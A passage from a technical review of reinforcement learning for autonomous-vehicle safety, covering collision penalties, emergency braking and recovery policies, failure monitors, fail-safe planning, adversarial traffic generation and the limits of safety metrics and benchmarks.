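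At 50 km/h, the same car would have stopped about 17 centimetres short of the pedestrian. Slowing down slightly beforehand can therefore matter more than anything the car does afterwards. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that apply this idea by preparing for several possible futures at once. Near a parked van, for example, the car follows a path that suits both an empty road and a pedestrian stepping out, and commits to one plan only when it knows which situation it faces.

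If every collision has a cost of 1, an impact at 5.7 metres per second counts the same as one at 15. Once a crash is certain, the learner then has little reason to brake, and if the reward also penalises hard braking, it may do best by not braking at all. The cost therefore has to depend on how severe the collision is. With the squared-speed penalty in *How to Brake?*, the two impacts would have penalties of 33 and 225. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) proposes going further by using the predicted impact speed to estimate how badly people would be hurt.

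A cost based only on speed makes gentle collisions very cheap. With the squared-speed penalty, 225 bumps at 1 metre per second cost as much as one impact at 15. A designer can avoid this by adding a fixed cost for any contact:

$$c = c_0 + k v^2.$$

The designer also has to decide whose injuries count. *Emergency Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Using Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes a controller that, when a crash is unavoidable, tries to move the impact to a part of the car where nobody is sitting. This protects the passengers, but in some crashes it could increase the danger to people outside the car.

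### Practising emergency manoeuvres

Training can provide the missing experience by starting every episode just before an accident. Merola, Falchi and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Damage Minimization in Critical Events for Self-driving Vehicles*, did this in CARLA with three scenes: the car ahead brakes suddenly, another car speeds across a junction, or an oncoming car swerves into the lane. Each episode lasted six seconds. Ten times a second, a DQN used images from one camera to choose a combination of steering and braking or acceleration. The collision penalty ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the force of the impact, so the policy could learn to soften a crash it could not avoid.

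The average reward levelled off at about −10 after 6,000 episodes, which took around five hours on an inexpensive graphics card. Merola and colleagues interpret this as the car avoiding almost every collision, with rare mild impacts. However, they give no collision rate, and the average also includes rewards and penalties for distance, speed and steering, so it cannot confirm their interpretation. They also measured the reward on the same scenes they used for training. On the road, a separate detector would have to decide when to give the policy control, and they left this to future work.

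Theodoridis and colleagues taught ReCogDrive to brake by showing it what to do. They kept the path that the human driver had taken in each edited scene, but changed the speed along it so that the car braked at

$$a=\min\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\,\Delta s},\;8\ \text{m/s}^2\right),$$

where $v_0$ is its initial speed and $\Delta s$ is the distance to a point one metre short of the object. For a pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a car at 15 metres per second, this gives the maximum of 8 m/s². The training data included scenes in which even full braking could not prevent a crash, so the model also practised slowing down as much as possible.

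To stop it from braking at every inserted object, a third of the training scenes had the object beside the path instead of in it, and another third were unedited. After this brief training, seeing an object in the path raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 percentage points, up from 0.5 before it. The score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

The braking also carried over to unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead. In these tests, the researchers changed only the car's reported speed to make a collision imminent. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Nearly half the plans were still unsafe, though some scenes may have left too little time to stop. The tests scored only one four-second plan per scene, so they do not show how the car would respond as the danger developed.

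### Returning to states the policy can handle

A car that has avoided one collision must still drive safely afterwards. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) therefore defines recovery as a return to a state from which the existing policy would drive safely forever. These states make up the policy's feasible set. A state outside the set is recoverable if some corrected policy could bring the car safely back into the set in finite time.

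They give each state $s$ a recoverability score $G(s)$, which satisfies

$$G(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the feasible set,}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\ \beta\,\max_a G(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1. If the fastest safe return takes $T$ steps, the score is $\beta^T$. With $\beta=0.99$, a state ten steps from safety scores 0.90, and a state with no safe way back scores 0.

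The original policy $\pi$ stays frozen, and a second network learns a correction $\delta$:

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s).$$

The gate $g$ is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the car drives exactly as before. PPO trains the correction, with a reward of 1 for returning to the feasible set and 0 otherwise.

Guan and Li cannot compute the two sets exactly for real traffic, so they train networks to estimate them. The feasibility network learns from simulated drives by the original policy. If a drive ends in a collision or leaves the drivable area, every state before the failure is labeled 0. Otherwise, every state is labeled 1. The gate opens when estimated feasibility is below 0.3 and estimated recoverability is at least 0.1. It closes only when estimated feasibility exceeds 0.9, which prevents it from switching rapidly on and off.

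They tested the method on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy failed in 244 of them. They compared the method with conventional reinforcement learning, which retrained the whole policy.

| Policy | Failures repaired | New failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Conventional reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |
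| Recoverability policy editing | 117 | 13 | 140 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this leaves out the 13 new failures. The reduction is 43% when those are counted. The two methods repaired about the same number of failures, and editing's main advantage was that it did so little damage elsewhere.

That advantage is probably smaller than it appears in this comparison. Both methods trained only on scenarios where the original policy had failed, so the retraining included no ordinary driving to help the policy keep its existing skills. ReCogDrive kept nearly all its ordinary performance when a third of its training scenes were unedited, and a similar mixture might have prevented many of the 593 new failures.

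In about 42 of the 244 original failures, the gate never opened, so the original policy kept control throughout. Better estimates of danger might prevent some of these failures, but others may have been unrecoverable.

Braking is not always the right emergency response. In one scenario Guan and Li examined, the car was approaching a red light when another vehicle began to enter its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car kept slowing down and collided with the other vehicle. With the edited policy, it briefly sped up three times, reaching 8.2 metres per second, and passed with about half a metre to spare. Without either of the first two interventions, the car crashed.

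The half-metre margin in this example is narrow, and the other vehicle followed its recorded path, so it could not react to the ego vehicle. Speeding up towards a red light may also break the law. The published scores for compliance with traffic rules cover only the scenarios that were originally safe, so they do not show whether the repairs caused violations.

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe if every disturbance leaves the car in either the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof assumes that each action has one certain outcome and that the car knows both sets exactly. The tested system had only estimates of these sets, based on drives of limited length. The theorem also doesn't establish how often real traffic would push the car beyond recovery.

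If no action can prevent a collision, the method has no goal left. The pedestrian example has a recoverability score of 0 because every action leads to a collision. If the gate is closed, it stays closed, and the original policy decides whether to brake. A car using this method would still need a way to make unavoidable crashes less severe.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

An emergency policy or fallback system needs to take over in time. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that predicts failures from a DQN's $Q$ values. It groups situations with similar $Q$ values and records which groups occur during a drive. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then estimates the probability that the drive will end in a crash. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this probability exceeds 50%.

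On a simulated three-lane highway, the monitor predicted 40 of the 59 crashes in 1,000 drives. It also raised false alarms in 46 of the 941 drives without a crash, or about one in 20. If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, more than half of the stops would be unnecessary.

The warning came about three time steps before the crash on average, and sometimes only one. Braking at 8 m/s² for three steps would slow the car by 24 m/s if each step lasts one second, which would prevent many crashes, but by only 2.4 m/s if each step lasts a tenth of a second. Zolfagharian and colleagues say the monitor predicts violations about halfway through an episode. That is roughly true here, but the highway drives it correctly flagged lasted only about seven steps.

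It did much better on two standard control problems. It predicted all 99 failures in balancing a pole on a cart, an average of 104 steps ahead, and all 132 failures in driving an underpowered car up a hill, an average of 74 steps ahead. Neither task involves other road users, who can turn a safe situation into a dangerous one within a step or two.

Raising an alarm only when the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds 50% reduced false alarms on the highway from 46 to 38, but waiting for more certainty can make the alarm miss crashes or come too late. The researchers let every drive continue after an alarm, so the experiment measures how well the alarms predicted crashes but does not show how many crashes a fallback would have prevented.

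Training the monitor also requires examples of failure. Its highway training data contained 222 crashes in 4,000 drives. If the policy crashed once in a million drives, collecting 222 crashes would take about 222 million drives. And since the monitor relies on the policy's $Q$ values, it may miss a danger that the policy has missed.

A correct warning is useful only if it changes what the car does. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the Alpamayo models' written explanations usually called for slowing down or stopping, but most of the planned trajectories still did not brake enough. Explicitly instructing the models to stop immediately did not prevent most of the collisions either. These results are a reason to send an alarm to a separate fallback system instead of back to the policy.

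### Keeping an escape route ready

A fallback planner is most likely to work if it prepares its manoeuvre before anything goes wrong. Magdici and Althoff (2016), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a planner that always keeps a reserve manoeuvre, called a fail-safe trajectory, to bring the car to an emergency stop.

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, refined the idea and tested it on a BMW 7 Series. Their system repeats three steps:

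1. The main planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier finds the latest point on it from which the car could still escape, whatever legal movements the others make.
3. From that point, the system plans a fail-safe trajectory to a state that will remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

The car may follow the new plan only if all of this succeeds. Otherwise it continues with the last verified plan, including its fail-safe trajectory if necessary. The main planner can be a learned policy. The researchers even tested the system with random steering and acceleration as the proposed motion.

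The guarantee depends on other people driving legally. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this "legal safety". The car can adjust its predictions after someone breaks a rule, but a sudden violation may leave it no time to escape.

The fail-safe trajectory also affects normal driving. From 15 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 14 metres, while gentler braking at 4 m/s² takes 28. If the car plans for the gentler stop, it needs twice as much clear road and will reject more of its normal plans. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

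### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback usually aims to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state it can remain in when it cannot finish its journey, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. Zheng and colleagues' formal definition requires the car to reach this state in finite time, stay safe on the way and then remain there. A proposed change to the United Nations' draft rules on automated driving, listed on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. The newer term is more accurate because a stop can reduce one risk while creating another.

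A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop. In fog or just beyond a bend, the driver may not see the stationary car from that far away. Zheng and colleagues warn that a fail-safe manoeuvre can itself cause a collision if other drivers do not behave as the model assumes. They also warn that simple switches to a backup are often too cautious for highway speeds.

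Continuing to drive can be safer than stopping. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a verifier for driving decisions proposed by a language model, gives the example of a highway fallback that ends with the car switching to a verified adaptive cruise controller. The car then follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance instead of stopping in its lane. This requires working sensors. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" for a complete loss of external positioning, which can bring the car to a halt using only wheel-speed and steering sensors, but those sensors cannot detect an obstacle in its way.

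The car also has to recognise that a sensor has failed. Many fallback designs assume it can do so immediately, but Zheng and colleagues note that real faults often develop gradually, as when a sensor drifts out of calibration. The car may then switch to its backup system too late, or keep switching back and forth.

A remote operator could help with decisions that can wait, such as how to get past a blocked road after the car has stopped. In the pedestrian example, the collision happens about 1.4 seconds after the pedestrian appears, which leaves a person almost no time to understand the scene and respond. The rules for remote help were also unsettled in early 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Wrap-up of the 19th (February 2026) session* (2026) lists the priority of remote assistance among the questions the United Nations drafting group still had to resolve.

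## Can training on generated dangerous situations make up for their rarity?

An emergency policy or a failure monitor has to learn from examples of dangerous situations, and ordinary driving provides very few. A simulator can produce them on demand. The simplest way is to make the other cars behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, and then correct for the difference in frequency.

### Raising the crash rate and correcting for it

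Suppose a car crashes once in a million episodes. In 100,000 episodes of normal simulated traffic, it will most likely not crash. If the surrounding cars cut in and brake so much more often that crashes become 1,000 times as frequent, 100,000 episodes produce about 100 crashes. Counting each as 1/1,000 of a crash gives a total of 0.1, and dividing that by 100,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million, to within about 10%. Normal traffic would take 100 million episodes to give an estimate that precise.

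This is importance sampling, the method that Frank and colleagues used for rare failures in a telecommunications network. In general, the estimated crash rate over $n$ episodes is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability of episode $x_i$ in real traffic and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the altered traffic.

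The weight $p/q$ can vary widely between episodes because it is a product with one factor for every decision by every driver. Suppose eight cars surround the ego vehicle for ten seconds and each makes ten decisions per second, which gives 800 factors. For simplicity, assume each decision has a 1% probability of being a cut-in in reality and 2% in the simulator. Every cut-in then multiplies the weight by 0.5, and every other decision multiplies it by about 1.01. An episode with 16 cut-ins, the average in the simulator, has a weight of 0.04, while one with eight has a weight of 12. Over all simulated episodes, the weights average 1, but their standard deviation is about 7.6. For 20-second episodes, it is about 59. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, even though the simulator raises the probability of a cut-in by only one percentage point per decision.

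### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) keeps the product short by changing very few decisions. The background cars behave like recorded human drivers nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous with a probability it has learned. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities, so each contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the product.

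It is this network that the method trains. The self-driving car is only being tested, and it learns nothing.

Training the network is hard because most moments of traffic contain no information about crashes, a problem called the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning therefore keeps only the steps at which a crash is a real possibility within the next second or so, and joins them together. In one of the generated crashes, a car cuts in and forces the ego vehicle to brake. Nothing critical happens for 2.8 seconds, and then a second car changes lanes and causes a collision. The method deletes the 28 steps in between, so the credit for the crash passes directly back to the cut-in.

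The researchers first trained the traffic to cause as many crashes as possible. PPO made no progress when it used all the data, but it learned to cause crashes when it used only the critical steps, which were 0.7% of the total. In one case, three cars boxed in the ego vehicle.

They then trained the traffic so that the true crash rate could be estimated from fewer episodes. On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million episodes of natural traffic, each 400 metres long, and once in 312 episodes of the trained traffic. Estimating the true rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 episodes instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. This saving was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes carried unequal weights in the estimate. With equal weights, about 9,400 episodes would have been enough.

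For simulated trips of 25 km, the testing needed fell by a factor of about 940. On two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones, 156 tests on one and 117 on the other replaced more than 20 million tests per track.

All of this speeds up measurement. Feng and colleagues left training the driver to future work, but noted that the near misses their traffic generates could be useful for it. In July 2024, their laboratory released the code for a project on training the driver, *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024). University of Michigan Engineering then announced in *Self-driving cars* (2026) that training on both near misses and outright failures had improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility. This fits Liu and Feng's argument that crashes alone cannot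 teach a policy which action was better. The relative gain is large, but it doesn't tell us how safe the car became. Cutting crashes by 90%, for example, could mean going from one in 1,000 episodes to one in 10,000.

### Should training keep the weights?

The weights are essential for measuring a crash rate, but the designer can choose whether to use them when training a driver. This choice matters in the overtaking example, where the careful policy averaged 0.60 and the risky one 0.62, after crashes had lowered the risky policy's average by 0.1.

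Suppose the simulator makes those crashes ten times as frequent. If training uses importance-sampling weights, each crash counts one-tenth as much, and the risky policy still scores higher, at 0.62. The learner needs fewer episodes to find this out, but the weights can't fix a reward function that penalizes crashes too lightly. If training drops the weights, the risky policy's score falls to about −0.28, and the careful policy scores higher.

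CeSoR, the risk-averse method that made a lead car's hard braking more common, keeps the weights. Adversarial training drops them and looks for the policy that does best in the worst traffic:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;J(\pi,f).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $f$ describes how the other road users behave, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of behaviours that count as plausible. Without the weights, the policy is trained for traffic more hostile than it will normally meet, so it may become too cautious. How cautious it becomes depends largely on which behaviours $\mathcal F$ includes.

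### Turning recorded traffic into attacks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, use a model of human driving to decide what is plausible. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training, and "closed-loop" here means that the attacks adapt to the policy as it learns. It starts from recorded scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each nine seconds long, and turns one other vehicle into an attacker:

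1. A prediction network looks at the first second of the scene and proposes 32 paths the attacker might take, each with a probability.
2. The program retrieves the last five paths that the ego vehicle drove in this scene, along with how likely each was under the policy.
3. It scores each of the 32 paths and picks the highest.
4. The ego vehicle drives the scene with the attacker on that path, and the policy learns from the result.

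The score of attack path $i$ is

$$P_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}P_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}},$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of the attack path, $P_j$ is the likelihood of the ego vehicle's path $j$, and $k_{ij}$ is the step at which the two first collide. Pairs that never collide add nothing. The factor $\alpha$ is 0.99, which favours early collisions because predictions become less certain over time.

Suppose the five ego paths are equally likely, with $P_j=0.2$. An attack path with probability 0.10 that hits all five at step 30 scores 0.10 × 0.74 = 0.074. A more natural path with probability 0.30 hits only one of them, at step 20, and scores 0.049. A violent swerve with probability 0.001 hits all five at step 10 and scores 0.0009. CAT picks the first path, but it would pick the swerve if no other path led to a crash. The score therefore discourages implausible attacks without ruling them out.

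Generating a scene takes about three seconds, which makes it practical to create new attacks throughout training. STRIVE, an earlier method, takes two to three minutes per scene.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on 400 scenes and tested it on 100 others. They compared CAT with training on the recorded traffic alone, with hand-written attack rules, and with attacks fixed in advance against the path the human driver had taken. The table shows the average share of the route the car completed, then how often it crashed into another vehicle.

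| Training traffic | Test in recorded traffic | Test in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 72.9% / 19.9% | 63.5% / 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% / 15.6% | 56.7% / 30.3% |
| Attacks fixed in advance | 68.9% / 17.2% | 63.5% / 37.0% |
| CAT | 72.5% / 13.4% | 67.6% / 28.2% |

CAT cut crashes by about a third in both tests, with almost no loss of progress. Training on rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the car completed ten percentage points less of its route in recorded traffic, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to over-caution. Recorded traffic is the fairer test because CAT generated the attacks in the other one, so its policy had already trained against the same kind of attack.

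These results are good evidence that a policy learns more from plausible attacks adapted to it than from crude or fixed ones. They are much weaker evidence that generated attacks can make up for rarity. The policy trained on recorded traffic crashed in a fifth of its nine-second tests, so crashes were never rare for it. CAT may have helped mainly by giving a poor policy more concentrated practice, and the benefit could be larger or smaller for a policy that crashes once in a million episodes. Even with CAT, the car crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes.

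The attacker also follows its chosen path whatever the ego vehicle does, whereas a real driver who cuts in will often brake or swerve back after noticing the other car. The policy therefore gets no practice in situations where both drivers try to avoid the crash.

### Attacks that no driver could survive

A generator rewarded for collisions may create scenes in which the ego vehicle cannot avoid a crash. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that suddenly rams the ego vehicle from a blind spot behind it. If every action ends in the same penalty, the policy cannot learn which action is better. But the penalty still lowers the estimated value of the moments before the attack, which may be how a policy trained on such scenes learns to keep away from traffic altogether.

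Their system, AlignADV, asks the generator for scenes that are hard for the current policy but solvable by some policy:

$$\min_{\phi'}\;J(\pi,\phi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\phi')\ge\delta.$$

Here $\phi'$ is the generated scene, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\delta$ is the return that counts as safe. Nobody can check every possible policy, so AlignADV uses a rule-based expert driver to build pairs of preferred and rejected scenes. It then adjusts the generator with direct preference optimisation, a technique best known from language models, which makes preferred scenes more likely relative to rejected ones.

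The second part of AlignADV selects the training scenes. A separate network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, without running the simulation. The training set mixes ordinary and generated scenes, and the selection changes as the policy improves. This is useful because the variance of a success-or-failure outcome is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the success rate. A scene that the policy passes half the time has a variance of 0.25, about 25 times that of a scene it passes 99% of the time, so the policy can learn far more from each drive through it.

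Mei and colleagues report that their method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baseline methods, and that it had fewer collisions and completed more routes in both normal and adversarial traffic. The gain in normal traffic matters most because over-caution would show up there first.

I expect the choice of expert to limit what this can teach, because a scene where the rule-based driver fails may still have a solution.

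 A better driver might have braked earlier or found a gap that the rules ignore, and those are lessons worth learning.

Unsolvable scenes can also be worth keeping if the crash penalty grows with impact speed, because the policy can then practise softening the collision.

Guan and Li object to selecting whole scenes. A dangerous scene can contain moments that the existing policy already handles, moments from which it could recover with help, and moments when nothing would work. Retraining on the whole scene changes the policy's behaviour in all of them and can damage skills it already had, as happened in their comparison.

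Language models can also help build the scenes. In *LLM-attacker* (2025), an earlier project by Mei and colleagues, several language-model agents analyse a recorded scene and choose which road user becomes the attacker. An optimiser then computes the attacker's path. CAT instead picks the attacker using a label in the dataset, and the labelled vehicle is not always the most dangerous one. A policy trained on LLM-attacker's scenes had about half the collision rate of one trained on normal scenes.

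### The case for more driving instead

Supporters of plain reinforcement learning at scale can reply that nobody needs to design attacks if the learner drives enough. An early result from Waymo supports them. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, but adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38% in the scenes most likely to end in a collision. Those scenes came from recordings, so the gain did not depend on an artificial attacker.

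Gigaflow, the self-play simulator that covered 1.6 billion km, provides stronger evidence. Its policy achieved the best results of its time on three driving benchmarks, including tests on recorded human traffic, although it was trained without human driving data. Self-play produces many dangerous situations by itself. Early in training, all the cars drive badly and endanger each other. As they improve, the traffic becomes harder to exploit and the remaining conflicts subtler. The cars also react to each other, unlike CAT's attacker.

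But as the policy improves, its copies stop making the mistakes it most needs to practise against, such as those a drunk driver makes. Sisask and colleagues kept some reckless drivers in the mix by drawing each driver's collision penalty at random, but these drivers are reckless only in ways that the reward function makes worthwhile. The method therefore doesn't reproduce errors that gain the driver nothing, such as driving the wrong way down a motorway by mistake.

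Training on generated attacks can be combined with large-scale simulation, but little evidence yet shows which contributes more. CAT's gains were measured against a policy trained on 400 short scenes, while Gigaflow's policy trained on billions of simulated interactions without a deliberate attacker. A direct test would take a policy already trained at Gigaflow's scale, train it further on generated attacks, and count the crashes that remain.

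### Denser traffic and unfamiliar towns

A policy trained on generated scenes still has to handle conditions that differ from those scenes. Tests of this ability usually change one condition at a time, such as the number of cars.

In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on recorded drives from the CARLA simulator. A second network learned to predict what would happen next, and the policy practised on these predictions, 16 steps at a time, instead of in the simulator. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, rated how safe each recorded situation looked. Where the rating was low, training put less weight on collecting reward.

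They then tested the policy on a four-lane road with increasingly heavy traffic and compared it with FOSP, an earlier method that also trains on predicted futures.

| Vehicles on the road | VLM-SAFE: score | VLM-SAFE: succeeded | FOSP: score | FOSP: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 272 ± 140 | 20% | 159 ± 138 | 10% |
| 100 | 196 ± 128 | 19% | 111 ± 107 | 9% |
| 150 | 140 ± 116 | 15% | 66 ± 72 | 8% |

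When the traffic tripled, VLM-SAFE's average total reward per drive fell by 48% and FOSP's fell by 59%. The scores varied so widely that the difference between the two declines means little. Both policies also failed most of their drives before the traffic changed, and the results do not include collisions, so the test shows that denser traffic hurts performance but not how much more dangerous the car became.

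The model's safety ratings generally fell as danger rose, but it still rated some scenes as fairly safe when a collision was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues had to cap those ratings by hand. They attribute the errors to the model's poor recognition of accidents in simulated images and to the use of recordings from skilled drivers, who rarely crashed. Some of the few crashes were rear-end collisions that the front camera could not capture. Generating imaginary futures from safe recordings therefore doesn't escape the problem of rarity, because the networks that generate and judge those futures were also trained on hardly any crashes.

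Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in one CARLA town at night, in heavy rain and fog, and then moved it to two others. For one of these, Town02, they adapted the policy so that the actions it chose, the road users it paid attention to and how uncertain it was stayed similar across the towns. The adapted policy completed 85.0% of its drives there, compared with 80.3% and 72.1% for two other versions. Its collision rate was 0.005 per kilometre, compared with 0.006 and 0.007.

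Those collision rates are too close to tell apart without a lot of driving. Over 1,000 km, they would amount to five, six and seven collisions, and differences that small could easily be chance. Even the lowest rate, one collision every 200 km, is thousands of times the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers.

The policy succeeded in every drive in Town05 without any adaptation, compared with 91.2% of drives in the town where it was trained. Moving to an unfamiliar town should not improve the policy's driving, so the drives in Town05 were probably easier. To judge transfer from the success rate in a new town, we also need to know how well a policy trained in that town does there.

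### From the simulator to the road

Every CARLA town has the same physics, rendering and kind of simulated drivers. Moving a policy between towns tests whether it has memorised a map, but moving it to a real street changes all of these at once. Uddin and colleagues list the move to real streets as future work.

Errors in the physics matter most in exactly the situations that adversarial training targets. Suppose a simulated car can always brake at 8 m/s², and the policy learns that from 15 metres per second it can safely wait until an obstacle is 16 metres away. In the simulator it stops with about two metres to spare. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at

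$$\sqrt{15^2-2\times4\times16}\approx 9.8\ \text{m/s},$$

or 35 km/h. In gentle driving, the same error would hardly show. Training with many different levels of grip makes the policy less dependent on any one of them, but it then has to detect a slippery road or leave a larger gap everywhere.

Visual differences between simulation and reality are another obstacle for end-to-end policies, which work directly from camera images. *RAD* (2025) reduces these differences by training in photorealistic copies of real streets, built by 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique reconstructs a place from recorded images as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured shapes that a computer can render from new viewpoints. The policy can therefore leave the recorded path, make mistakes and still receive roughly the images a real camera would have captured. RAD's policy had about a third of the collision rate of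 policies trained by imitation when tested in reconstructed streets that it had not trained on.

A reconstruction of a recorded drive is a better test than another CARLA town, though it is still a simulation. Its images are most accurate near the recording car's path, which a car in an emergency is likely to leave. It also cannot provide a lorry's weight or show how a startled cyclist would react.

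### Dangers that the generator leaves out

Each generator can change only some parts of a driving situation. CAT changes the path of one vehicle and cannot generate a pedestrian or cyclist who behaves dangerously. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation, and add that 500 scenes cannot cover every kind of accident. Feng and colleagues refer to a six-layer scheme for describing driving situations, and their traffic covers two of the layers, road layout and moving objects. The other layers, which include weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, stay the same.

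A generator can also miss dangers that it is able to produce. It often uses a stand-in for the car under test to decide which moments are critical. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the generator will rarely produce situations that the stand-in handles well, even if the real car is unsafe in them. For example, if the stand-in can handle cut-ins from the left but the real car can't, these cut-ins will stay as rare as in natural traffic. A test of ordinary length will then probably include no crashes of that kind, so the estimated crash rate will be too low.

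Yang and colleagues address this by combining several stand-ins to cover more kinds of weakness, and they adjust the mixture as test results come in. In training, the same mismatch would deprive the policy of practice where it is weakest. CAT avoids part of this problem by targeting paths the learner itself recently drove, but it can still choose only among the 32 possible paths its traffic model predicts.

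## How can anyone tell whether a learned driver is safe enough?

If a traffic generator leaves out a danger, the crash rate measured in its simulated traffic will be too low. Most researchers use simpler measures in simulation, while companies cite the distance their cars have driven on real roads.

### What the scores measure

Most driving studies sort episodes by how they end. The collision rate is the share of episodes that end in a crash, the success rate is the share in which the car arrives, and the freezing rate is the share in which the car neither crashes nor arrives before time runs out. A reader needs all three because a car that never moves can have a collision rate of zero.

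Studies define their measures differently. Cao and Yun counted justified waiting as freezing. Isele and colleagues began timing only once their filter had found a safe action, so their times omit some of the waiting. A test of a filter on traffic in Aachen left out collisions caused by other vehicles.

A driving score combines progress and safety in one number. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of systems tested in that simulator, originally used

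$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_iP_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the fraction of route $i$ that the car completes. The factor $P_i$ starts at 1 and shrinks with each breach. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its route scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route perfectly and stops.

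Like a reward function, this score implies a level of acceptable risk. Suppose a car has completed 80% of a route without a breach. If it stops there, it scores 80. If it finishes the route but has a probability $q$ of hitting a pedestrian on the way, it scores $100-50q$ on average, so continuing gives a higher average score whenever $q$ is below 40%. The score can rank research systems, but a high score is weak evidence that a car is safe.

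Other benchmarks are stricter. The standard score for nuPlan, the collection of recorded city driving that Guan and Li used, gives a drive zero if the car being tested causes a collision with another vehicle or a person. The same policy can therefore score fairly well on one benchmark and very badly on another.

### Why results from different benchmarks cannot be compared

In highway-env, a lightweight simulator, cars are rectangles on a flat road and the policy usually receives their exact positions and speeds. CARLA can supply camera images instead, so a CARLA policy may crash because it failed to detect something. In replay benchmarks, which use short clips of recorded traffic, the other cars often cannot react to the car being tested, so they may hit it when a real driver would have avoided it.

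Episode length alone can greatly change a collision rate. A policy that crashes on average once in 1,000 seconds of driving, with the same risk at every moment, would crash in 0.9% of nine-second clips and 26% of five-minute routes.

Designers also choose how much danger to include in a simulation. Hu and colleagues' MetaDrive roads often had simulated accidents in the way, while the cars in Zhang, Kacem and colleagues' junction always obeyed the priority rule. Neither matches how often dangers occur on real roads. A 5% collision rate in one benchmark therefore can't be converted into a rate in another, or into crashes per kilometre on real roads.

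Comparing two policies on one benchmark is more useful, provided that both get the same scenes, inputs and time limit. The results show which policy did better under those conditions.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes $n$ test drives without a crash. If its true crash rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

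$$p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand episodes without a crash are therefore consistent with a crash rate as high as 0.3%. DSAC-H drove 600 km in simulation without a collision, which is consistent with as many as one collision every 200 km. One crash in the test raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

The rule applies only if the drives are independent and represent the traffic the car will meet, and if the policy doesn't change during the test. Running 100 scenes ten times each gives less assurance than running 1,000 different scenes once, because a policy that handles a scene once will probably handle it again.

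The same arithmetic applies to miles. To show that it crashes less often than people do, a car must drive about three times the average human distance between crashes without crashing. The first three human rates below are those Waymo uses for the cities where it operates, and the last is a round figure for the whole United States.

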